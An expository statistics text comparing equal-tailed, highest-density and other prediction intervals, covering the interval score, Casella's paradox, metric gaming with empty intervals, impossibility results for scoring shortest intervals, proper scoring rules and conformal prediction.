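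For a small error in the scale, coverage changes at the rate u·f(u) − l·f(l), where l and u are the ends of the interval. This rate is 0.150 for the highest-density interval and 0.068 for the equal-tailed one. Each 1% by which the forecaster underestimates the mean therefore lowers coverage by about 0.15 percentage points for the highest-density interval and 0.07 for the equal-tailed one. The highest-density interval also loses more coverage in the paint forecast. If true mean demand were 120 litres instead of 100, with the same shape of distribution, the equal-tailed interval would cover 92.8% of weeks and the highest-density interval 90.6%.

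Average coverage can hide this weakness. If the true mean is 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half, the equal-tailed intervals cover 94.6% of outcomes overall and the highest-density intervals 94.7%. The forecaster can see the difference only by measuring coverage separately for the periods when the mean was higher than forecast.

Misjudging the short tail has the opposite effect. Suppose the exponential forecast is right except that 3% of weeks have no demand. The equal-tailed interval misses all of those weeks, so its coverage falls to about 92%, while the highest-density interval includes zero and still covers about 95%. Which interval is safer depends on which tail the forecaster is more likely to get wrong. For a skewed forecast, that is usually the long tail, because the data contain few of the rare events that determine it.

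### Calibrated first, then shortest

The usual rule for comparing interval forecasts is to keep those with the right coverage and prefer the shortest on average. Askanazi and colleagues reason that a shorter interval with the same coverage presumably draws on better information. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent weeks, where the standard deviation of the forecast errors was 1 or 2, an interval that always extended 3.3 either side had 95% coverage and a length of 6.6. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of week apart would use 1.96 either side in calm weeks and 3.92 in turbulent ones, which would keep coverage at 95% in each and reduce the average length to 5.88.

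Askanazi and colleagues justify the rule with a two-player game. The forecaster chooses an interval, and an adversary chooses a penalty rate k, which can be anything from zero to infinity. The forecaster's expected loss is

length + k · (1 − α − coverage),

and the adversary gains whatever the second term adds to that loss. Both players know the rules and hold the same beliefs about the outcome, so the forecaster can work out the adversary's reply to each choice:

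- If coverage is below 1 − α, the second term is positive. The adversary makes k infinite, and the forecaster's loss is infinite too.
- If coverage is above 1 − α, the second term is negative. The adversary sets k to zero, so the forecaster gets no credit for the extra coverage but still bears the extra length.
- If coverage is exactly 1 − α, the second term is zero whatever k is, and only length matters.

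The forecaster's best choice is therefore the shortest interval with exactly the nominal coverage.

This rule is a sound way to build an interval, but a poor way to compare forecasters whose intervals fall short of the target coverage. It assigns an infinite loss to both an interval with 94.9% coverage and one with 50%, so it can't rank them, even if the first is also shorter.

Askanazi and colleagues assume records long enough that chance doesn't affect the measured coverage. Over 200 weekly forecasts, a perfect forecaster has a 42% chance of recording less than 95% coverage, and the rule, applied strictly, would then reject the intervals. Allowing some tolerance encourages forecasters to aim for less than 95%. If the forecast distribution is exponential, aiming for 93% shortens the interval by 11%, and the forecaster would still pass Christoffersen's rate test on 200 forecasts about three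 times in four.

Minimizing average length also makes coverage uneven across situations, even when average coverage is exactly right. Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, warn that the shortest intervals with a given average coverage tend to cover too much when the spread is small and too little when it is large. Extra coverage adds less length in calm weeks, because the density at the ends of the interval is higher, so covering more in calm weeks and less in turbulent ones reduces the average length. In the example, the shortest intervals with 95% average coverage cover 97% of calm weeks and 93% of turbulent ones. They average 5.79 in length, only 1.5% less than the 5.88 of intervals that cover 95% of both, and they miss more often in the weeks when errors are largest.

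To rank intervals that undercover, Askanazi and colleagues also consider a version of the game with an upper limit on k, which makes the loss the length plus a finite penalty for each percentage point of missing coverage. They suggest using the logarithm of the length, so that a limit of 1 makes one missing point as bad as 1% of extra length. That limit is far too lenient for a normal forecast, where cutting coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval by 4%, so they suggest a limit of about 5 or more.

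A limit of 5 is still too low for the exponential, where the last percentage point of coverage accounts for 6.7% of the length. A forecaster under this penalty would do better with a 92% interval than a 95% one. Another problem, which Askanazi and colleagues point out, is that the logarithm of the length falls without limit as the interval shrinks to zero, so forecasters who knew about the rule in advance would report intervals of zero length.

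### Casella's paradox

A more direct approach is to fix an exchange rate between length and coverage from the start. Each forecast has the loss

λ · length − (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss),

where λ is the price of a unit of length, measured in hits. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied how losses of this kind can lead to absurd intervals. They worked with estimates of an unknown mean, but the problem is the same for forecasts.

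Askanazi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an outcome that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One forecaster reports the correct 95% interval, from −1.96σ to 1.96σ, and has an expected loss of 3.92λσ − 0.95. Another reports the single point 0, which has no length and never contains the outcome, so its loss is 0. This useless forecast has the lower expected loss whenever σ is greater than 0.242/λ, which is 2.42 when λ = 0.1.

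The price of coverage explains why. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss keeps widening the interval as long as the density at its ends is above λ, because up to that point each extra unit of length brings in more than λ hits. With λ = 0.1, the best intervals are:

| σ | Best interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.66 to 1.66 | 90% |
| 2 | −2.35 to 2.35 | 76% |
| 3 | −2.27 to 2.27 | 55% |
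| 4 | a single point | 0% |

As σ rises from 2 to 3, the outcome becomes more uncertain but the best interval gets shorter. At σ = 4, the density is below 0.1 even at the peak, so any interval loses more for its length than it gains in coverage. A 95% interval is best only if λ equals the density at its ends, which is 0.0584/σ for a normal forecast. An evaluator would need to know the true distribution to set λ, and would have to change it whenever the spread changed.

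Casella and colleagues proposed a penalty that levels off as the interval gets longer, such as length/(length + c) for some constant c. The penalty then never exceeds the reward for one hit, and the best interval no longer shrinks to a point. But its coverage still depends on the spread. With c = 10, the best interval for a normal outcome covers 96% when σ is 1, 97% when σ is 10 and 99.9% when σ is 100.

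Another remedy is to measure length in standard deviations. Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, proves that this restores the usual confidence interval for a normal mean. He still advises against combining length and coverage in a single linear loss, and prefers to minimize expected length subject to a minimum coverage.

Skewed forecasts support his caution, because dividing by the standard deviation corrects for spread but not for shape. If λ is set to 0.0584 per standard deviation, so that the best interval for a normal outcome covers 95%, the best interval covers 94.2% for the exponential and 93.6% for the lognormal with σ = 1. These errors are modest, but the standard deviation is also sensitive to very rare outcomes. In the earlier paint example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge order raises the standard deviation of demand from 71 to 122 litres.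 Coverage of the best interval would rise from 94.9% to 97.1%, although the 95% intervals barely move.

Owen (2025) faced the same difficulty when comparing methods for small samples in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. He notes that statistics has many rules of thumb, but none for how much wider an interval may reasonably be to reduce undercoverage by one percentage point. A method with both better coverage and shorter intervals than another is clearly preferable, but he finds this rare among serious methods. In other cases, he plots coverage against length and leaves the choice to judgment.

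### Gaming the two measures with empty intervals

A method with the right coverage and a shorter average length is not always better. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, show this with two doctors who predict how long patients will take to recover. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob picks a quarter of his patients at random and tells them 0 to 0 years, meaning they will recover at once. He tells the rest 0 to 5 years. Both doctors have 60% coverage (0.75 × 80% for Bob), but Bob's average length is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4.

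In general, a forecaster can keep average coverage at 1 − α by issuing an empty interval with probability 1 − p and otherwise an interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p. This reduces the average length when the extra coverage adds less length per percentage point than the coverage the interval already has. Alice's first 60 points add 4 years, or 0.067 years each, while the next 20 add one year, or 0.05 each.

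A forecaster who already issues the shortest possible regions gains nothing from the trick, because Clémençon and Thomas's result means that each further percentage point of coverage adds at least as much length as the average of the points before it. For an exponential forecast at 95%, leaving 2% of intervals empty raises the average length from 3.00 to 3.42. When the trick does work, a shorter region must exist that reaches the same coverage without it. If recoveries in Alice's data were spread evenly over the first four years, a range of 1.33 to 5 years would also cover 60% of patients, and its length of 3.67 years would be less than Bob's average.

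Leaving some intervals empty saves more length when the intervals include a wide gap that outcomes rarely fall in. For the builder who wants about 80 or 500 litres, the shortest single 90% interval is 471 litres long. Leaving one interval in twenty empty reduces the average length to 461 litres. A 90% region in two pieces, with none left empty, totals only 132 litres.

Min and colleagues created such a gap in a simulation where the errors formed two clusters, one above the prediction and one below. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that set interval widths from errors on held-out data. At a nominal level of 80%, leaving 4% of the intervals empty reduced the average length from 21.9 to 21.3, while coverage stayed at about 80%.

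They also tested the trick on ten real datasets at the 90% level, leaving 5% of the intervals empty. The average length fell in nine of the ten, by up to 5%, while coverage stayed at about 90%. But they had deliberately added a constant error to the predictions, which accounted for most of the intervals' length. On the bicycle rental data, the ordinary intervals were 20.5 long with an added error of 10 and 80.5 long with an added error of 40. Removing the error would have shortened the intervals far more than the trick did. Min and colleagues prove that the trick always lengthens the intervals when the errors in a basic conformal method are normal and centred on zero.

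Coverage and average length are therefore not enough to establish that a method is better, but the results don't show that any published method gets its short intervals from this trick. Min and colleagues say they are not criticizing existing methods. They are concerned about complicated methods that use random numbers in training or prediction, where a similar effect could occur unnoticed. A researcher could also retrain such a method several times and report the run with the shortest intervals.

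They propose another measure, interval stability, to detect this. For each case, the evaluator runs the method repeatedly with the same calibration data and computes the variance of the interval's length, then averages the variances over all cases. A method that always gives the same interval for the same case has a value of zero. Bob's value is 4.7, because the length of his intervals for any one patient varies between 0 and 5 years.

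A high value doesn't prove that a method is gaming the measures. Min and colleagues also tested a legitimate method that learns how the spread varies from case to case and gives somewhat different results each time it is trained. On two of the ten datasets, its value was slightly higher than the trick's. A forecaster could also game the measures and still get a value of zero by leaving every twentieth interval empty according to a fixed rule.

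Coverage by group may not reveal the trick either, because the empty intervals are spread equally across the groups. On the bicycle data, the trick raised coverage in the worst month from 82.6% to 85.7%. Owen penalizes the root mean square of the lengths to discourage highly variable intervals. Bob would do worse than Alice under this penalty, with a figure of 4.33 years against her 4. But in the simulation at 80%, the trick still lowers the figure from 21.9 to 21.7, so the penalty would not detect it.

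Grouping the forecasts by width is a simpler and more reliable check. An empty interval never contains a continuous outcome, so the narrowest group would have no hits.

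## Why the interval score rewards equal tails

Coverage counts every miss the same. If an interval for the paint ends at 279 litres, demand of 280 litres is one miss, and so is demand of 900. The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, charges for the length of the interval and for the distance of each miss. For an outcome y and an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the score is

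(u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

Lower scores are better, and an evaluator compares forecasters by their average scores. At 95%, 2/α is 40, so each litre by which demand falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 litres of length. The paint's equal-tailed interval, from 12.1 to 278.6 litres, scores 266.5 in a week when it contains demand and about 1,120 in a week when demand is 300 litres.

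### Two quantile penalties in one

Suppose the merchant raises the upper end of a 95% interval by one litre. The score rises by 1 for the extra length, but falls by 40 whenever demand is above the new end. Raising the end is worthwhile as long as demand has more than a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding it, so the best upper end is the 0.975-quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 0.025-quantile. Neither choice depends on the density at the ends, which determines where the highest-density interval lies.

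The score is in fact a sum of two penalties for quantile forecasts. The usual penalty for reporting x as the p-quantile is p(y − x) if the outcome y is above x, and (1 − p)(x − y) if it is below. Its expected value is lowest when x is the true p-quantile. Apply it to l with p = α/2 and to u with p = 1 − α/2, and add the results:

- If y is inside the interval, the sum is (α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y), which equals (α/2)(u − l).
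- If y is above the interval, the sum is (α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u), which equals (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u).
- If y is below the interval, the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y), by the same steps.

As Owen shows, dividing by α/2 gives the interval score.

A scoring function is consistent for a quantity, such as a quantile or an interval, if reporting the true value always gives the lowest expected penalty. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected penalty. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if a strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean is elicitable because squared error is strictly consistent for it. The variance is not elicitable. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because its two ends are quantiles.

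Brehmer and Gneiting show that essentially every strictly consistent score for the equal-tailed interval is a sum of two quantile penalties, possibly after an increasing change of scale. For example, an evaluator could apply Winkler's formula to the logarithms of the interval's endpoints and the outcome. The best report would still be the same two quantiles, but any interval starting at zero would have an infinite score. Apart from rescaling, Winkler's score is the only one that treats the two sides alike and whose value stays the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

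The interval score also avoids Casella's paradox, because the penalty for a miss and the interval's length both grow with the spread of the outcome. For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the correct 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68σ. Reporting only the central point has an expected score of 31.9σ, so this useless forecast scores worse at any σ.

The interval score also works for counts. Brehmer and Gneiting calculate that the four valid 80% intervals in the earlier example with outcomes 0 to 3 all have an expected score of exactly 3, because each extra unit of length lowers the expected penalty by one unit.

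### One correct forecast, two scores

The interval score penalizes a forecaster who reports the highest-density interval of a skewed forecast, even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose the outcome is exponential with mean 1 and two forecasters both know this. One reports the 95% equal-tailed interval and the other the highest-density interval:

| Interval | Ends | Length | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
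|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.025 to 3.689 | 3.66 | 1.01 | 4.68 |
| Highest-density | 0 to 2.996 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

When an exponential outcome exceeds a given point, it does so by 1 on average, wherever the point is. The expected penalty for upper misses is therefore 40 times their probability. That probability is 2.5% for the equal-tailed interval and 5% for the highest-density interval. The highest-density interval is 0.67 shorter, but its expected penalties are 0.99 higher. For the paint, the expected scores are 328 litres for the equal-tailed interval and 351 for the highest-density interval.

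A forecaster who has the wrong distribution but reports equal tails can outscore one who has the right distribution but reports the highest-density interval. Suppose a third forecaster believes the exponential mean is 0.81, which is 19% too low, and reports the equal-tailed interval for that belief, from 0.02 to 2.99. Its coverage is only 92.9%, yet its expected score is 4.99, slightly better than the 5.00 of the correct highest-density interval. The two intervals are almost identical, so their scores barely differ, even though one comes from a perfect forecast and the other from a poor one. A forecaster who puts the mean 24% too high and reports equal tails also beats the correct highest-density interval.

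Askanazi and colleagues give an example in which the better-scoring interval is worse in both length and coverage. The outcome has the Beta(1, 10) distribution used earlier, and the nominal level is 75%. The first forecaster reports the shortest interval. The second aims for the equal-tailed interval but puts the lower end 0.010 too high and the upper end 0.026 too high:

| Interval | Length | Coverage | Expected interval score |
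|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed, with both ends too high | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second interval misses about 21% of outcomes on the low side, but these misses add little penalty because none is more than 0.023 below the lower end. It misses 9% of outcomes on the high side, compared with 25% for the shortest interval, and misses there add larger penalties because the upper tail is long. With correctly placed ends, the equal-tailed interval would have scored 0.255.

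Whether this ranking is a fault depends on what the evaluator asked for. If the evaluator asked for the 0.125- and 0.875-quantiles, the second forecaster came closer. If the evaluator asked only for a 75% interval, the first forecaster met the request exactly with a shorter interval but still scored worse. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that the interval score is unsuitable when the evaluator knows only the nominal level and not which quantiles the forecasters used.

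### A comparison of intervals for a proportion

The same preference affects comparisons of intervals for parameters. In *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, Hofer and Held (2022) used the score to rank eleven methods for calculating an interval for a proportion from a sample, such as the share of infections that a test detects. Four of the methods were Bayesian. Each used either an equal-tailed or a highest-density interval, with either a uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to proportions near 0 and 1.

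For 95% intervals and samples of 10 to 100, highest-density intervals scored better than equal-tailed intervals when the true proportion was 0.5, and worse when it was near 0 or 1. To rank the intervals overall, Hofer and Held averaged the expected score over all true proportions. With equal weights, the equal-tailed interval with a uniform prior came first, and in samples of ten the highest-density interval with the Jeffreys prior came third from last. With more weight on proportions near 0 and 1, the equal-tailed interval with the Jeffreys prior came first in samples of ten, and the highest-density interval with a uniform prior second.

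The choice of score guarantees that the equal-tailed interval performs best when its prior matches the weights, a result Hofer and Held call remarkable. Averaging over true proportions with a given set of weights is the same as treating the proportion as random, with those weights as its prior. For each possible sample, the interval with the lowest expected score then runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile of the posterior, which is the equal-tailed interval for that prior. Hofer and Held note that the score is proper only for equal-tailed intervals. The comparison is more informative about methods that all aim for equal tails, such as the popular Wald interval, which came last under both sets of weights.

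### No score for the shortest interval

An evaluator who wants the shortest interval would need a different score. Askanazi and colleagues set two requirements for it. Its expected value should be lowest at the shortest interval with the nominal coverage, and the evaluator should be able to calculate it without knowing the true distribution. None of the scores they examined met both.

Some came close. If a score depends only on the interval's length and on whether it contains the outcome, the best report has equal density at both ends, as a highest-density interval should. The trouble is the level. One such rule, by Schlag and van der Weele, applies to outcomes with a known range. A forecaster earns nothing for a miss and

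(1 − length/range)^λ

for a hit, where the evaluator chooses λ. With λ = 10/3, the best report for a Beta(1, 10) forecast is exactly the shortest 75% interval. For a forecast spread evenly over the same range, the best report with the same λ covers only 23%. To get 75% coverage from both, the evaluator would have to know which distribution was true and change λ to suit.

Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score can succeed for broad classes of distributions. Their simplest proof uses an example by Frongillo and Kash. Take two distributions, A and B, and a nominal level of 95%:

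- A puts 95% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, so its shortest interval is 0 to 1.
- B puts 95% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest interval is 0 to 2.
- Both spread the other 5% evenly between 2 and 5.

A mixture of the two puts weight w on B and 1 − w on A. However small w is, some of the 95% lies between 1 and 2, so an interval from 0 to 1 holds less than 95%. An interval starting above 0 would have to extend far past 2 to recover the lost probability. The shortest interval for every mixture is therefore 0 to 2, the same as for B.

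Suppose a strictly consistent score existed. Let D be the expected score of the interval from 0 to 1 minus that of the interval from 0 to 2. D must be negative when A is true and positive when B is true. An expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so

D(mixture) = (1 − w) · D(A) + w · D(B).

D increases linearly from a negative value at w = 0 to a positive one at w = 1. For small enough w it is still negative, so the interval from 0 to 1 has the better expected score. But 0 to 2 is the shortest interval for every mixture, so a strictly consistent score would make D positive for every w above 0. Therefore no such score can exist for a class that contains A, B and their mixtures.

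The proof works because a tiny change in the distribution can change the shortest interval abruptly, whereas an expected score can only change gradually. With w = 0.01, the interval from 0 to 1 still covers 94.5%, but the shortest interval that covers 95% is twice as long.

### How far the impossibility extends

Few forecasters use distributions made of flat blocks, so Brehmer and Gneiting also prove the result under a weaker condition. The class only has to include one distribution with a gap (a stretch with no probability) next to its shortest interval, together with shifted and stretched copies of that distribution and their mixtures. For levels above 50%, mixtures of almost any distribution with a bounded range can produce such a gap.

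For counts, the shortest interval has no strictly consistent score for a different reason, which is that two intervals can tie for shortest. Suppose 4 orders has a probability of 75%, and 3 and 5 orders have 7% each. At the 80% level, the ranges 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 are equally short and both hold 82%, so a strictly consistent score must give them equal expected scores. If the probability of 5 orders drops to 3%, only the range 3 to 4 holds enough probability, so it must have the better expected score. A mixture of three parts of the first distribution to one part of the second gives 5 orders a probability of 6%. Both ranges then hold at least 80% and should tie, but the weighted average of the expected scores still favors 3 to 4.

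Even if infinite penalties are allowed, no score makes the shortest interval the best forecast for every distribution. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any class that contains all distributions with bounded densities. Infinite penalties do help at a nominal level of 100%, where the shortest interval is the whole range of possible outcomes and a score can impose an infinite penalty for any miss.

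These proofs do not cover the case in which every density is positive everywhere and so has no gaps, which includes the mixtures of normal distributions that forecasters often use. Fissler and colleagues expect that no score works in that case either. The question still seems to be open in late 2026, and nobody appears to have proposed a score that works for such mixtures.

A strictly consistent score for the shortest interval can exist for narrow classes of distributions. If everyone accepts that the outcome is normal, the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one, and the interval score is strictly consistent for it. If everyone accepts that the outcome is exponential, the shortest 95% interval runs from zero to the 0.95-quantile, and the penalty for that quantile is enough to score the interval. But an evaluator comparing models with different shapes can't rely on either assumption.

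### Fixing the length instead of the level

The problem becomes solvable if forecasters are asked instead for a modal interval, which has a fixed length and is placed where it holds the most probability. The evaluator only needs to count misses, because every forecaster's interval has the same length and the one with the highest probability misses least often. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the number of misses is essentially the only strictly consistent score for the modal interval, whereas most elicitable quantities have many such scores.

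For the paint, the modal interval of length 236.1 litres is the 95% highest-density interval. This doesn't provide a way to score highest-density intervals in general, because the evaluator would have to know the right length before asking for the interval, and that length changes from week to week as the forecast becomes more or less certain.

Modal intervals therefore suit decisions in which the interval's length is fixed, such as the search for the sunken boat, which has a set number of days. They show where the outcome is most likely to be, but they show how uncertain it is only if the forecaster also states the probability that it falls inside the interval.

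### The product loss and a third interval

Researchers who train neural networks to produce intervals face the same choice of score, because the network learns whatever interval minimizes the loss. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, object that training on two fixed quantiles gives needlessly wide intervals when outcomes are skewed. Learning every quantile and then picking the narrowest valid pair is harder, and they warn that choosing the narrowest pair can reduce coverage. Their alternative uses the product

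κ = (y − l)(y − u),

which is negative when the outcome is inside the interval and positive when it is outside. The loss is (1 − α)κ for a miss and −ακ for a hit. They prove that minimizing its expected value gives coverage of exactly 1 − α, without specifying how the misses divide between the two sides.

The loss does determine that division, however. De Leon and colleagues showed in July 2026 that it targets what they call the mean-preserving interval, in which the average of the outcomes inside equals the overall mean. The result follows from setting the slopes of the expected loss to zero. Let H be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The slopes with respect to u and l give

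E[(Y − l)(H − (1 − α))] = 0 and E[(Y − u)(H − (1 − α))] = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (u − l) · E[H − (1 − α)] = 0, so coverage is 1 − α. Substituting that into either equation gives E[Y · H] = (1 − α) · E[Y]. Dividing by the coverage shows that the mean outcome inside the interval equals the overall mean.

For a symmetric forecast with one peak, all three kinds of interval coincide. For the paint at 95%, they differ as follows:

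| Interval | Ends (litres) | Length | Below | Above | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-density | 2.1 to 238.3 | 236.1 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 351 |
| Equal-tailed | 12.1 to 278.6 | 266.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 328 |
| Mean-preserving | 15.2 to 320.1 | 304.9 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 341 |

The mean-preserving interval is the longest of the three. The rare large weeks contribute a lot to the mean, so the interval has to include most of them to keep its own mean at 100 litres. For an exponential outcome with mean 1, it runs from 0.04 to 4.77 and is 29% longer than the equal-tailed interval. For forecasts like these, using the product loss alone works against the aim of shortening intervals.

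Pouplin and colleagues get narrower intervals by adding to the loss a separate term that can reward short length. They report that the full method does better than existing methods on standard benchmarks. De Leon and colleagues' result doesn't contradict those tests, but it means that the product loss can't be the cause of any shortening of intervals for skewed forecasts like the paint's. The same slope calculation shows that a penalty on length lowers coverage at the loss's minimum below 1 − α, unless the researcher raises the target level to compensate.

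De Leon and colleagues add a "tilt" to the loss, a number that sets how far the mean inside the interval should be from the overall mean. The right tilt turns the mean-preserving interval into the equal-tailed or the shortest one. But the right tilt varies between distributions, as their table of exact shifts (quoted earlier) shows, so no fixed value produces the shortest interval in general. The loss also grows with the square of an extreme outcome, so a single huge order can strongly affect the fitted ends.

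Another loss, which Askanazi and colleagues attribute to Rice and coauthors, is minimized by the standard interval, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Each of these losses is sound for its own target, so an evaluator has to check that the forecasters were aiming at the same target.

### Scoring the distribution

The simplest remedy is to score the predictive distribution from which the interval came. Two forecasters with the same distribution then get the same score, whichever interval they publish. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the scores that serve this purpose. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can achieve the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the distribution they believe. The two best-known examples for continuous outcomes are:

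- **The log score,** which is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. It is low when the forecast gave high density to what happened.
- **The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),** which is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome up to x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise.

The CRPS also has a form that is easy to calculate from posterior draws. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, it equals

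E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|.

The first term of the CRPS is the average distance between the draws and the outcome, and the second adjusts for the spread of the draws. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. The log score needs a density, which software may have to estimate from the draws.

In the exponential example, both scores correct the ranking that the interval score got wrong. The forecaster who knows the true mean of 1 now beats both of those who have it wrong:

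| Forecast mean | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.81 | 1.024 | 0.510 |
| 1.24 | 1.022 | 0.513 |

The two scores rank the wrong forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper scores can do this with imperfect forecasts even when data are unlimited, so the evaluator should choose a score that suits the application. The log score penalizes a forecast especially heavily when it gives almost no density to the outcome that occurs. If a forecaster used the correct exponential but ruled out outcomes above 7, which together have a probability of 0.09%, the expected log score would be infinite, while the CRPS would hardly change.

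Askanazi and colleagues go further and suggest replacing interval forecasts with full distributions. That seems unnecessary for publication, since intervals are easier for readers to understand than densities. A forecaster can submit the distribution for evaluation and still publish its highest-density interval.

### Asking for stated quantiles

When forecasters can supply only an interval, the evaluator should name the quantiles in advance. The interval score is a fair measure of their forecasts if the evaluator asks for the 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles, but not if the request is only for "a 95% interval".

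The interval score can also be adapted to quantiles that leave unequal tails. The penalty per unit of distance on each side is the reciprocal of that side's tail probability, so an evaluator who wants 4% of outcomes below the interval and 1% above would set it to 1/0.04 = 25 for lower misses and 1/0.01 = 100 for upper misses. This method can't score highest-density intervals, because their tail probabilities depend on the forecast. The penalties would be about 1,150 below and 20 above for the paint, but 40 on each side for a normal forecast.

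Asking forecasters for several pairs of quantiles brings the evaluation closer to scoring the whole distribution. Hofer and Held note that a suitably weighted sum of interval scores at several levels approximates the CRPS.

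## Recalibrating intervals on held-out data

Scores can rank forecasters, but correcting intervals that miss too often takes a separate step. If the merchant's 95% intervals have contained only 88% of past demand, the obvious correction is to widen them by an amount that would have brought past coverage to 95%. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees the average coverage even when the forecasting model is wrong. A forecaster with skewed outcomes still has to choose between equal tails and the shortest length, because the guarantee doesn't determine where the interval should lie.

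### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) open their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* with split conformal prediction, the version most common in practice. Suppose the merchant has 30 weeks of records and wants 80% intervals:

1. Fit the forecasting model to 21 of the weeks and hold out the other nine.
2. Forecast each held-out week and record a score for it, here the absolute error. In order, the nine errors are 4, 9, 13, 18, 22, 31, 40, 57 and 110 litres.
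3. Multiply the nominal level by one more than the number of errors, and round up. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 57 litres.
4. Extend the next forecast by that amount on each side. If the model forecasts 90 litres, the interval runs from 33 to 147.

The extra one in step 3 stands for the week still to come. Suppose the nine held-out weeks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The interval contains demand when that rank is 8 or lower, which has a probability of 80%. This holds regardless of the model's quality, because a poor model has large held-out errors and so gets wide intervals, but their coverage is still 80%.

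With n held-out errors, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors. With 18, step 3 uses the nineteenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return an infinite interval.

The guarantee is for average coverage across possible held-out samples and outcomes, so the coverage a merchant gets from one particular sample may be above or below that average. If the errors are independent and continuous, coverage at the 80% level has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across samples of nine errors. At the 95% level, with 200 held-out errors, the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

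### What the guarantee omits

The guarantee applies only to average coverage. The method above adds the same 57 litres every week, so its coverage will be too high in calm weeks and too low in turbulent ones, as with the earlier fixed-width interval.

If the situations are a few groups fixed in advance, such as seasons, the merchant can repeat step 3 within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this guarantees the coverage in every group. But each group has a smaller sample. If there are 200 held-out weeks, each season gets 50, and its 95% interval uses the 49th-smallest of its 50 errors.

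No method can usefully extend this guarantee to every value of a continuous predictor. Suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage at every temperature, whatever the distribution of temperature and demand. For any temperature and demand, such as 18.3 degrees and 9,000 litres, we could alter the true distribution so that a tiny fraction of weeks have exactly those two values. Under the altered distribution, a week at exactly 18.3 degrees always has demand of 9,000 litres, so the interval there must include 9,000 at least 95% of the time. But the merchant's past records would almost certainly look the same under either distribution, so the method must include 9,000 under the original one too. The same argument applies to every other demand. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such intervals have infinite length at least 95% of the time, even when the true distribution is smooth and simple.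 A forecaster could meet the same guarantee by ignoring the data and reporting every possible value 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise.

Drift is the other gap. If demand is growing, next week is not exchangeable with the held-out weeks, and the rank argument fails. Gibbs and Candès proposed a remedy in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the working value of α after each outcome:

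new α = old α + η · (target α − miss),

where miss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and η is a small step size. At a target of 5% with η = 0.005, each miss lowers the working α by 0.00475 and so widens later intervals, while each hit raises it by 0.00025.

The long-run miss rate then approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, but the guaranteed convergence is slow. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) gives a bound that, with these settings, puts the miss rate over N forecasts within 191/N of the target. That is 6.4 percentage points for 3,000 forecasts, and guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would take about 19,000. Actual coverage can be much closer to the target, as in the paper's simulations of strongly dependent series, where intervals with a 90% target and an absolute-error score covered 90.1% of outcomes.

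### Equal tails and shortest sets

Intervals built from absolute errors are symmetric around the forecast, so they suit skewed outcomes badly. If the merchant always forecasts the paint's mean, the 95% interval from a large held-out sample is almost the same as the standard interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and has the same faults.

Conformalized quantile regression (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts instead from estimates of the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the estimated interval, positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. The method moves both ends outwards by the adjusted quantile of these scores, or inwards if that quantile is negative.

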